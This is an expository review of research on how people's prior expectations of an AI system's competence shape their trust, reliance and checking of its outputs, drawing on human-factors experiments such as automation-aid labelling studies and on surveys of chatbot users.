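# How Users' Prior Expectations of AI Competence Shape Reliance and Oversight

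## What expectation, trust, reliance and oversight mean, and how they are measured

People usually have some belief about how well an AI system will do a task before they give it that task. This belief is called a prior expectation. For example, someone who has seen an assistant correct the grammar of essays well for months might ask it to plan four days in a city they have never visited. They have no evidence about its travel planning, but the grammar work has given them an expectation. Three groups of researchers have studied how such expectations affect people's use of machines, mostly without citing one another. Information-systems researchers ask why people keep using software, and human-factors researchers run experiments on people supervising autopilots, alarms and other automation. More recently, a third group has studied people working with large language models, the systems behind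 chat assistants. The three groups use overlapping terms for different things, so this section starts by defining the terms.

### Forecast, attitude, act, effort

Suppose the traveller thinks, before using the assistant, that about eight in ten of its suggestions will be sound. This is an expectation, a forecast of how well the system will perform on a particular task. Trust is an attitude, such as feeling comfortable letting the assistant plan the holiday. Reliance is an act, such as booking the hotel it names. Checking means verifying what the assistant says, such as looking up whether the museum opens on Mondays, and it takes effort.

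Expectation, trust, reliance and oversight often diverge. The traveller may forecast 80% and still feel uneasy because the flights are non-refundable. They may also feel no trust and book anyway because it is midnight and the fare is about to expire.

Most researchers use the definition of trust in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Expectation is a belief, trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill affect the later steps, which is why Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely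 determine, reliance".

They also judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well trust matches what the system can actually do. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability; when resolution is poor, a large drop in quality barely changes trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole. The traveller's trust lacks functional specificity because one overall impression covers both grammar and itineraries, which are different functions. Besides performance, trust can rest on whether the system's method seems sound (process) or whether its makers built it for this use (purpose). Here, a prior expectation concerns performance only.

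*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". People who trusted the automation more did not necessarily rely on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Trust scores alone are therefore weak evidence of what participants would have done.

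### When reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output that would have improved the result. The older human-factors terms are misuse and disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits. Algorithm aversion, one route to under-reliance, is avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms the alternative.

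Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. It is judged for each output, so a sensible overall level of use does not guarantee it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well without exercising any judgment.

Two further terms, automation bias and complacency, describe how people come to over-rely. Automation bias is using an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence, as when the traveller takes the suggested hotel instead of comparing hotels. Complacency is checking less often than the system's real error rate and the stakes warrant. One can calculate the warranted frequency from the error rate, the harm a mistake would cause and the effort a check takes. Checking rarely is therefore not always complacent,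 and few people need to verify a pocket calculator. Someone who checks diligently can still over-rely by looking at a wrong answer and missing the error.

Oversight is review of an AI system's work by a person with the ability and authority to correct, reject or stop it. To catch errors, an overseer needs everything an ordinary user needs.

### Compliance, and a narrower sense of reliance

Human-factors researchers who work on alarms use "reliance" more narrowly, to mean not acting while the system stays quiet. They call acting on an alarm "compliance". Residents comply with a smoke alarm when they leave the building because it sounds, and rely on it when they sleep while it is silent. The distinction comes from the engineer Joachim Meyer. On a strictly rational analysis, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right.

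Two small studies suggest that an expectation users form from one kind of output spreads to another kind from the same system. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had sixty students search blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each image, students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In two of the groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green ones, but the group whose red cues were right 75% of the time gave the green ones no weight. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not affect compliance with the red ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had already found this asymmetry in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), where 32 students steered a cursor while an aid monitored a gauge for them. Students whose aid gave many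 false alarms steered worse even while it was silent, evidently because they kept checking the gauge themselves.

From here on, "reliance" means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whether or not an alarm sounds. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls this "dependence" and uses "reliance" only for when no alarm sounds.

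### Measuring each one

The most direct way to measure an expectation is to ask for a number. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Before each task, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right. Because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% on the three tasks, they could compare every estimate with its actual accuracy and see beliefs from one task carry over to the next. Agree-or-disagree items don't allow that comparison. For instance, the standard item "Using AI increases my productivity" records a general opinion of AI, which may not bear on the task at hand.

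The timing of a question about expectations matters as much as its wording. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, asked participants how many of an AI advisor's five guesses they thought were correct, but only after they had worked with the advisor. Their answers therefore mixed their earlier beliefs with what they had just experienced. These estimates are useful, but they don't measure prior expectations, and if they correlate with reliance, either could have influenced the other.

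Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, most often a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Many reverse the five items that express distrust, then average all 12 into one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this is legitimate by having 1,485 people watch and rate both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The single score fitted the data poorly. Trust and distrust emerged as separate factors, so a middling average might come from someone indifferent or from someone with strong feelings both ways. Scharowski and colleagues also hold that behaviour alone cannot stand in for trust, and Patton and Wickens also found a separation between trust and behaviour.

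Reliance needs a record of behaviour, and researchers keep several kinds:

- Agreement is how often the final answer matches the AI's. It gives the AI credit for cases in which the person would have said the same anyway.
- Switch fraction avoids this by taking the person's own answer first and counting how often they change it to match the advice.
- Weight of advice does the same for numbers. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5.
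- Delegation is a choice, before seeing any output, between answering oneself and letting the AI answer. Biswas and colleagues used this one. It leaves the person nothing to inspect, so expectation has more room to decide the matter than it does when the output is on the screen.

These measures show whether reliance was appropriate only if the researcher separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that did this with objective measures and found 22 among 729 search results. The 22 experiments computed appropriate reliance in different ways, and the participants in 20 of them were novices.

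Willingness to pay measures the judgment with money at stake. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it on further ones, with $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid that price, not the bid, and used the tool. Bidding less than the chance is worth therefore saves nothing and risks missing a good deal, while bidding more risks overpaying. The best policy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth, which is $0.30 for someone indifferent to risk who expects success 60% of the time.

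A bid measures how much someone values using the tool, which depends partly on how often they expect it to succeed. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 among people who had seen one, three and five errors in ten. If bids reflected only expected success, they would imply success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, compared with the 90%, 70% and 50% that participants had seen. But participants had to write the prompts themselves, and some will have disliked the gamble or doubted their own prompting.

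Most of these measures fit language models poorly. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe that accept-or-reject scoring assumes a single answer known to be right or wrong, whereas a chat runs over many turns and one reply can be partly right. A user may keep the outline of an answer and reject two of its facts. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text users keep in the final version. They also suggest measuring checking directly, by recording clicks on sources, follow-up questions and whether users catch errors planted by the experimenters.

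### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

Even a correct count of accepted outputs can mislead, because it reflects both users' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their general tendency to accept or reject outputs whatever their quality. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people pick a signal out of noise, measures the ability as sensitivity (d′) and the tendency as response bias (c). A negative c means that users lean towards accepting.

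In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ruth and Omar each accept 80 of its answers and reverse the other 20.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Hit rate (H) | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 20% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Response bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] | −0.4 | −0.8 |
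| Final answers right (of 100) | 92 | 68 |

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two users would have the same agreement score. But Omar accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is what d′ = 0 means, and he would have scored higher, at 80, by accepting every answer.

Suppose both of them then read a glowing review and accept 90 answers instead of 80. Omar, who still can't tell right answers from wrong ones, accepts 72 correct and 18 wrong, and his score rises to 74. Ruth had been catching errors by checking, but now she checks less, accepts 78 correct and 12 wrong, and her score falls to 86. The higher expectation increased over-reliance in both of them, but it helped Omar, who had no way of spotting errors, and hurt Ruth, who did. So it matters whether an expectation shifts only a person's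 bias or also lowers their sensitivity by making them check less. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that accuracy and agreement scores can miss a shift in how much evidence people demand before they decide, and that experts are also susceptible to this shift.

Real users often look more cautious than Omar. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on medical images, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest predictions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By the formulas above, those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a lean towards rejecting advice. In one dataset, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 87% of the time and people did so 51% of the time, so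 accepting more of the AI's advice would have helped. These were classification tasks with a single answer to accept or reject, and people drafting text with a chatbot may behave differently.

The same arithmetic applies to oversight. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a detection task in which the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. An overseer who flags every output catches every error but is of no use, so the number of errors caught means little without the number of false alarms.

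### From expectation to result and back

These terms describe a causal chain. A person's expectation of the system affects how far they rely on it and how much they check. Reliance and checking then determine which results they see. For example, a traveller who doesn't check the opening hours the system gave will discover a mistake only on arriving to find the place closed, and won't discover it at all if their plans change. The person compares what they saw with what they expected. Information-systems researchers call a match confirmation, a better result than expected positive disconfirmation, and a worse one negative disconfirmation. The person then revises their estimate of the system's accuracy, which is called belief updating, and brings the new estimate to the next task.

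If every link from expectation to oversight holds, a mistaken expectation can persist. People who expect too much of the system do less of the checking that would expose its errors, while those who expect too little never use it enough to see it succeed. But any link may fail. Someone may forecast 95% accuracy and still check every line because their employer requires it or because the flights are non-refundable.

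## Where expectations of AI competence come from

The traveller in the last section expected good itineraries because the assistant had been good at grammar. People without such experience still have expectations, because they have read or heard about AI and because some trust machines more readily than others. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes Hoff and Bashir's model of trust, which has a dispositional layer that a person brings to any machine, a situational layer that depends on the task, and a learned layer that comes from experience.

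### Public messages

In the survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of US adults said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Companies, journalists and critics describe chatbots in very different ways, and several experiments have tested whether the description matters.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these experiments, run in November 2024 with 470 US adults who had no specialist knowledge of computing. Participants watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and the same primer on how language models learn from data. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another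 presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), while all groups rated bodily capacities close to 1. These ratings don't measure expected accuracy, since someone can think that a model reasons and still doubt its answers. The companion group trusted the models' outputs least, with an average of 4.31, against 4.77 in the tool group and values in between for the other two groups.

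In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants read a fictitious assistant's answers to eight obscure two-choice questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then gave their own. Half of the answers from the assistant, called Theta, were wrong. Half also contained a contradiction, for example that diving is possible and that the authorities have banned it. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants' answers matched Theta's 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% after no video.

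The machine video did make a difference when Theta's answer contained a contradiction. The machine group agreed with 57% of those answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but they have no such clue when a wrong answer to an obscure question is consistent. Across all groups, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), though that difference could be due to chance. The machine video may therefore have made people read more critically, but there is no sign that it helped them when the text contained no such clue.

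*The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages had even less effect on trust. Guidi and colleagues gave each of 280 Italian adults one text to read: a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI systems for medicine, insurance and personal relationships, and rated their trust in each. The researchers had predicted that both texts about AI would raise trust above the level in the recipe group, but neither did. The technical text was hard to follow (readers rated its comprehensibility 3.2 out of 5), which may have weakened its effect, but the history was easy to follow and also had no effect.

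The system's purpose mattered more. Participants trusted AI most for insurance, less for medicine and least for relationships. They also trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate content, although Guidi and colleagues had expected the reverse. Participants rated imaginary systems, so the ratings show what people think AI is suited to, not how they would use it.

Critics of AI coverage often object to wording that makes the systems sound human, such as saying that a model "thinks". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes readers' views, using a sample of 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. The wording made little or no difference to their views on questions such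 as whether AI will match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. A smaller group read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views shifted substantially, which shows that one sitting was enough to change opinions when the content was different.

All three experiments tested a single message about AI in general, so they can't show the effect of years of headlines. The next section covers labels on the particular system someone is about to use, which may have different effects.

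### General trust in machines

People who hear the same message about an AI still form different expectations of it. In *First impressions of a financial AI assistant*, 127 people recruited through an Austrian university campus answered questions about how readily they trust in general, then watched a two-minute video of a fictitious banking assistant they never used. The 36 people who trusted the assistant after the video had scored higher on general trust than the 62 who distrusted it, and they also rated it as more competent. Half the participants saw the assistant act on its own and half saw it wait for instructions, but this made no difference to trust or perceived competence.

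The general-trust scale had only three items, and they correlated poorly with one another. Such noise usually hides a relationship instead of creating one. But the comparison left out the 29 people with middling trust, which makes the difference look larger than it would if everyone were included.

Other researchers have found the same link. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's dispositional trust predicted their numerical estimates of the AI's accuracy, and Guidi and colleagues found that people with a more favourable attitude to AI gave their imaginary systems higher trust ratings overall. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people. The odds of having high trust in AI results were 21 times as high among respondents who called generative AI very or extremely useful as among those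 who called it not useful. They were only 2.3 times as high among people who were very familiar with the technology as among those who were unfamiliar with it. But these answers all came from one questionnaire, and people may call AI useful because they have found its results trustworthy.

### Experience with other tasks and tools

People may carry beliefs about an assistant from one task to the next, as they did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, because they expect ability to be general. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. They also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own.

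There is less evidence on whether experience with one product affects expectations of another. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, half the participants rated language models in general after working with Theta, and the other half rated them before. Among participants who had seen the companion video, those who worked with Theta first gave lower ratings of cognitive capacities (5.41 against 5.83), and the tool group showed a similar difference. A few poor answers from one unfamiliar product seem to have lowered these participants' opinion of language models in general. However, the effect did not appear when all four groups were combined, and the ratings again measured perceived mental capacities, not expected accuracy.

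Cognitive ratings also fell between the two experiments, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology. However, screening for the second experiment asked about use of language models instead of knowledge of AI, so the two samples may have differed from the start.

### Generalising from a single answer

People often try a new assistant on a question or two and judge the rest from that. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule that people follow in doing so the human generalization function. They measured it in three steps:

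1. A participant reads a question and estimates the chance that a language model will answer it correctly.
2. The participant sees how the model answered a different question.
3. The participant estimates the chance for the first question again.

Suppose someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, then lowers the estimate to 45% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong. The generalization function links the chemistry answer to the new estimate, and the belief change is minus 15 percentage points. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests. The tasks range from law and mathematics to reasoning puzzles.

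For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues used the text of the two questions to train BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimate. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which had changed them 81% of the time. It also predicted that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change a belief.

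Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second is good for all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

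As a hypothetical example, suppose the user gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions and the second model 300 questions, 100 of each kind. The first gets all 100 right. The second gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so its accuracy in use is 67%. The second model gives 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones than the first, so the user is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

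Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have. They scored the match from 0 to 1. For a user willing to use a model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, GPT-4 scored highest (0.57) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.47). For a user who requires 99%, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379).

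That reversal is weaker evidence than the example suggests. The gap between first and last was only 0.013, and the beliefs were BERT's predictions. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong. All eight scores imply that people would give the models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, which is overconfident but nearly the same for every model. The score is also an average over a model's errors, so it doesn't reflect how many there are. GPT-4's users could be slightly more overconfident about each error and still encounter fewer errors. The measurements therefore don't establish that greater capability backfired, although the argument shows that it can.

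All eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on newer ones. Vafa and colleagues expected the function to change as people understood language models better.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people generalise about AI by assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, a habit they call human projection. They compared people's predictions with the measured performance of an old model, GPT-3.5. On 414 mathematics problems from an international school test, the model got 82% right and people got 67% right. The model's success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance, with a reward for accuracy, expected it to do worse on the problems that people find harder. They also lowered their estimates more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed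 a hard one. Raux said on the podcast Colloquy that people overestimated the AI on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is usually right. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of its failures, all equally useless but some stranger than others. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person might misread the question that way, whereas a recommendation of baby food seems absurd. Absurd errors lowered the parents' estimates of Dewey's performance 80% more than understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen absurd errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dewey's absurd errors were a poor guide to its overall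 quality, though an absurd mistake by a person might well be a sign of incompetence.

Human-like presentation may strengthen this habit. In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should attempt a mathematics problem, and saw the result each time. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. After 60 choices, 55% of those shown an AI with a name and a typing effect had settled on that policy, compared with 73% of those shown a plain "black box". The groups were small, and both the display and the wording differed between them, but the result suggests that human-like presentation can affect what people learn from an AI's answers, even if it does little to change their opinions beforehand.

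People project more onto AI than their sense of which tasks are difficult. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants assumed that generative AI would make the same choices they would. This assumption is about the AI's preferences, however, rather than its competence.

### Whether expectations are too high or too low

Surveys find that people expect AI assistants to be useful but fallible. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly in May 2025. On average, they rated the accuracy of the answers they had received at 3.39 out of 5, and 81% said they had come across inaccurate answers in the past 30 days. Kelley and colleagues surveyed the wider US public in the same month, including people who never used AI. Of those respondents, 70% said that generative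 AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. People who didn't use generative AI trusted it least.

Users seem more cautious about health. Healthcare Dive reported a Pew survey in which 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it very or extremely accurate, compared with 65% for information from health care providers. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 regular users, participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever confidence rating or sources appeared beside them. Low accuracy ratings need not deter people, however. In a June 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 47% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful.

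None of these surveys can show whether the public expects too much or too little. A rating of 3.39 out of 5 does not translate into a percentage of correct answers, and someone who saw one error last month may have seen ten good answers or several hundred.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared numerical predictions with measured accuracy and found that expectations were too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones. An average across all problems would have hidden much of this, because the two errors partly cancel. The direction of the error may also change over time. The May 2025 surveys covered assistants of that period, and if AI improves faster than people revise their beliefs, an expectation that was accurate then will be too low now.

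## What changing a system's description does to reliance and performance

People who expect a lot from an AI system may also differ from sceptics in age, workload or liking for technology, and any of these could explain greater reliance on the system. Experimenters can rule out these explanations by giving everyone the same system and randomly assigning each person to read that it is excellent or that it is untried. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so if the first group relies on the system more, by a larger margin than chance would produce, the description is the cause.

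Showing that expectation is the cause takes more work. The description has to change people's forecasts of how well the system will perform, those forecasts have to change what people do, and what they do has to change the result. If the description doesn't change the forecasts, the experiment doesn't test the effect of expectations. A description can also change behaviour in other ways. People may learn from it which mistakes to look out for, think well of the manufacturer because of it, or use it to guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

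### Labels on a luggage-screening aid

Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann published an experiment of this kind in 2007. Participants looked for hidden weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and an automated aid gave a verdict on each image. The researchers told some participants that the aid was an "expert" and others that it was a "novice", although the two aids were identical. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) report in *Understanding Technology Acceptance* that the label made no difference when the aid was right 90% of the time. When it was right 70% of the time, people at first followed the expert more than the novice, but followed it less after seeing its mistakes.

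Madhavan and Wiegmann attributed the fall to the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines should hardly ever make errors. On this account, an error by a supposed expert does more damage because it contradicts more of what the user believed. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005), a dissertation reporting an experiment of the same design, compared automated aids with human advisers. Errors significantly reduced the use of "expert" automation relative to "expert" humans, but people depended more on the "novice" machine than on the "novice" human. In *Who's the real expert here?*, a later experiment with similar labels, however, participants choosing a route for a military convoy tended to trust the human adviser more.

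An unflattering description can increase reliance compared with giving no description. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had 40 students screen 400 luggage images for knives with an automated aid that was right 70% of the time in one half of the task and 90% in the other. One group knew only that they would have an automated aid. The other group also read how the aid worked and that it was a recent development whose credibility nobody had yet established. The informed group trusted the aid more (an average score of 6.90 against 5.59). When the aid was 70% accurate, they agreed with it 74% of the time when it reported no knife, compared with 63% in the uninformed group. This difference disappeared at 90% accuracy. The informed group also agreed more often when the aid reported a knife (62% against 55%), but that gap could be due to chance.

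Madhavan suggests that knowing how the aid worked gave people a sense of understanding and control. The same group was also told that the aid was new, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that giving people a description is a different change from making the description more favorable, and the two may have opposite effects.

### A warehouse aid described as proven or untested

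Mayer and colleagues ran three experiments as part of a project for the tractor maker Deere & Company. In the first, they asked 53 students how often automated systems in general work as intended, and the average answer was about 89%. About ten minutes later, the students heard either a favourable or an unfavourable description of an automated system for managing a warehouse. The two descriptions were equally long but differed on the company's history, the technology, the amount of testing and the expected performance. Students who heard the favourable version now expected 95%, and those who heard the unfavourable version expected 72%. Forecasts varied much more in the unfavourable group, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points against 4, evidently because the description left students to guess how bad the system was.

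In the second experiment, students kept a moving square inside a box while an automated aid watched for obstacles in front of a simulated tractor. They could check the aid by holding down a key that showed the field, but they couldn't control the square while doing so. The aid was right about 90% of the time. Over half an hour, students who had heard a favourable description checked an average of 2 times, and those who had heard an unfavourable one checked 31 times. A third group heard no product description, but was told that the system was highly reliable but could make errors, and what a missed obstacle and a false alarm were. This group checked 33 times, even though its forecasts (77%) were closer to the favourable group's (86%) than to the unfavourable group's (59%).

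These differences are very large, but they come from 13 people. A simulator fault spoiled the data of seven others, and Mayer and colleagues removed two more because they checked far more often than everyone else. One of those two had heard the favourable description. Only five people were left in that group, so including that person would have changed its average a great deal.

The third experiment was larger, with 60 students and 60 adults aged about 71 on average. Participants matched barcodes on incoming packages while an aid alerted them when a truck was full and ready to leave. They could look inside the truck, but doing so hid the barcodes. The favourable description presented the aid as the latest model from a company that had worked on such technology since 1975, with a proven record and no errors expected. The unfavourable description presented it as the first prototype from a company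 that had entered the field in 2000 and had not begun testing it, with some errors likely. A third group again heard only that the aid was very reliable but could make two types of error, which were explained.

Participants handled 160 trucks in four blocks of about 20 minutes each. The aid was right 90% of the time in the first three blocks. In the first block, students relied on it 58% of the time after the favourable description, 41% after the unfavourable one and 35% after the explanation of error types. Older adults relied on it about equally after the favourable and unfavourable descriptions, but 21 percentage points less after the explanation of error types than after the favourable description.

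Mayer and colleagues concluded that the effect of the descriptions had disappeared by the second block, because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. But a difference can lose significance without getting much smaller. The table shows how much the groups differed in acting on the aid's alerts. The first row compares students given the favourable and unfavourable descriptions. The second compares students whose alerts were always correct with those whose alerts were sometimes false, a real difference in the aid itself.

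| Difference in acting on alerts (percentage points) | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable against unfavourable description | 15.8 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Always correct against sometimes false alerts | 21.2 | 30.6 | 36.5 |

The gap between the descriptions hardly changed from the first block to the second, then shrank somewhat in the third. (The averages printed for the first block would make that block's gap 9 points instead of 15.8, but they don't fit the other figures in the analysis.) Meanwhile, the gap caused by the aid's real behaviour kept growing. So experience came to matter much more than the description, but the data don't establish that the description stopped mattering after 20 minutes.

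In the fourth block, the aid's accuracy fell to 60% without warning. By then, the descriptions made no detectable difference in either age group. But students whose alerts were always correct acted on them 45 percentage points more often than students who got some false alerts.

The group that heard about error types forecast about the same performance as the favourable group but relied on the aid least, so its forecasts were a poor guide to its reliance. Mayer and colleagues suggest that knowing what an error looked like helped members notice and remember errors, which led them to underestimate the aid. A warning may have a different effect once errors occur. Mayer and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu in which pilots who knew that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance less after its errors than pilots who did not know.

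### Stated percentages

People have to infer a success rate from descriptions like "well proven" and "prototype". Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people a rate directly in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. Their participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told one group that the aid was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

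At the start, people expected the aid to perform as the researchers had said it would. Those told 90% stopped overestimating it after the first day, but those told 60% underestimated it throughout both experiments, even after four days. If people had simply updated on what they saw, both groups' forecasts should have approached 75%.

Despite these differences in perception, use of the aid differed little between groups and generally stayed the same or rose with experience. Avoiding the aid therefore can't explain the lasting pessimism. The people who had heard 60% presumably saw about as many successes and errors as the others but judged them differently, perhaps because errors confirmed what they had heard.

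Stated accuracy has more effect when people receive advice on a prediction of their own. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*) ran large randomised experiments that varied both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. They measured trust with ratings and reliance by how often people switched to the model's prediction. They found that both kinds of accuracy mattered, and that the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what people then observed. In a later experiment, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*) also varied how confident the model was in its predictions. Stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people's willingness to follow the model more than its confidence did, especially once they had seen how it performed.

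People don't always understand what a percentage means. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment on detecting deception, in which participants saw a machine's predictions with or without a statement of its accuracy. They trusted the predictions more when the stated accuracy was 87% than when none was given. But they also trusted them more when it was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss when the only options are "genuine" and "deceptive". The increase at 50% mostly disappeared when the researchers also expressed the percentage as a frequency, giving the number of correct predictions out of a total.

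People seem to have given the machine some credit merely for having an accuracy figure. Other kinds of information can have the same effect. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and to match similar-looking animals with the help of machine recommendations. They tried four types of information about the system, and all four increased trust in the recommendations. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations on tasks they mostly got right, even when the information indicated that the system was unsure.

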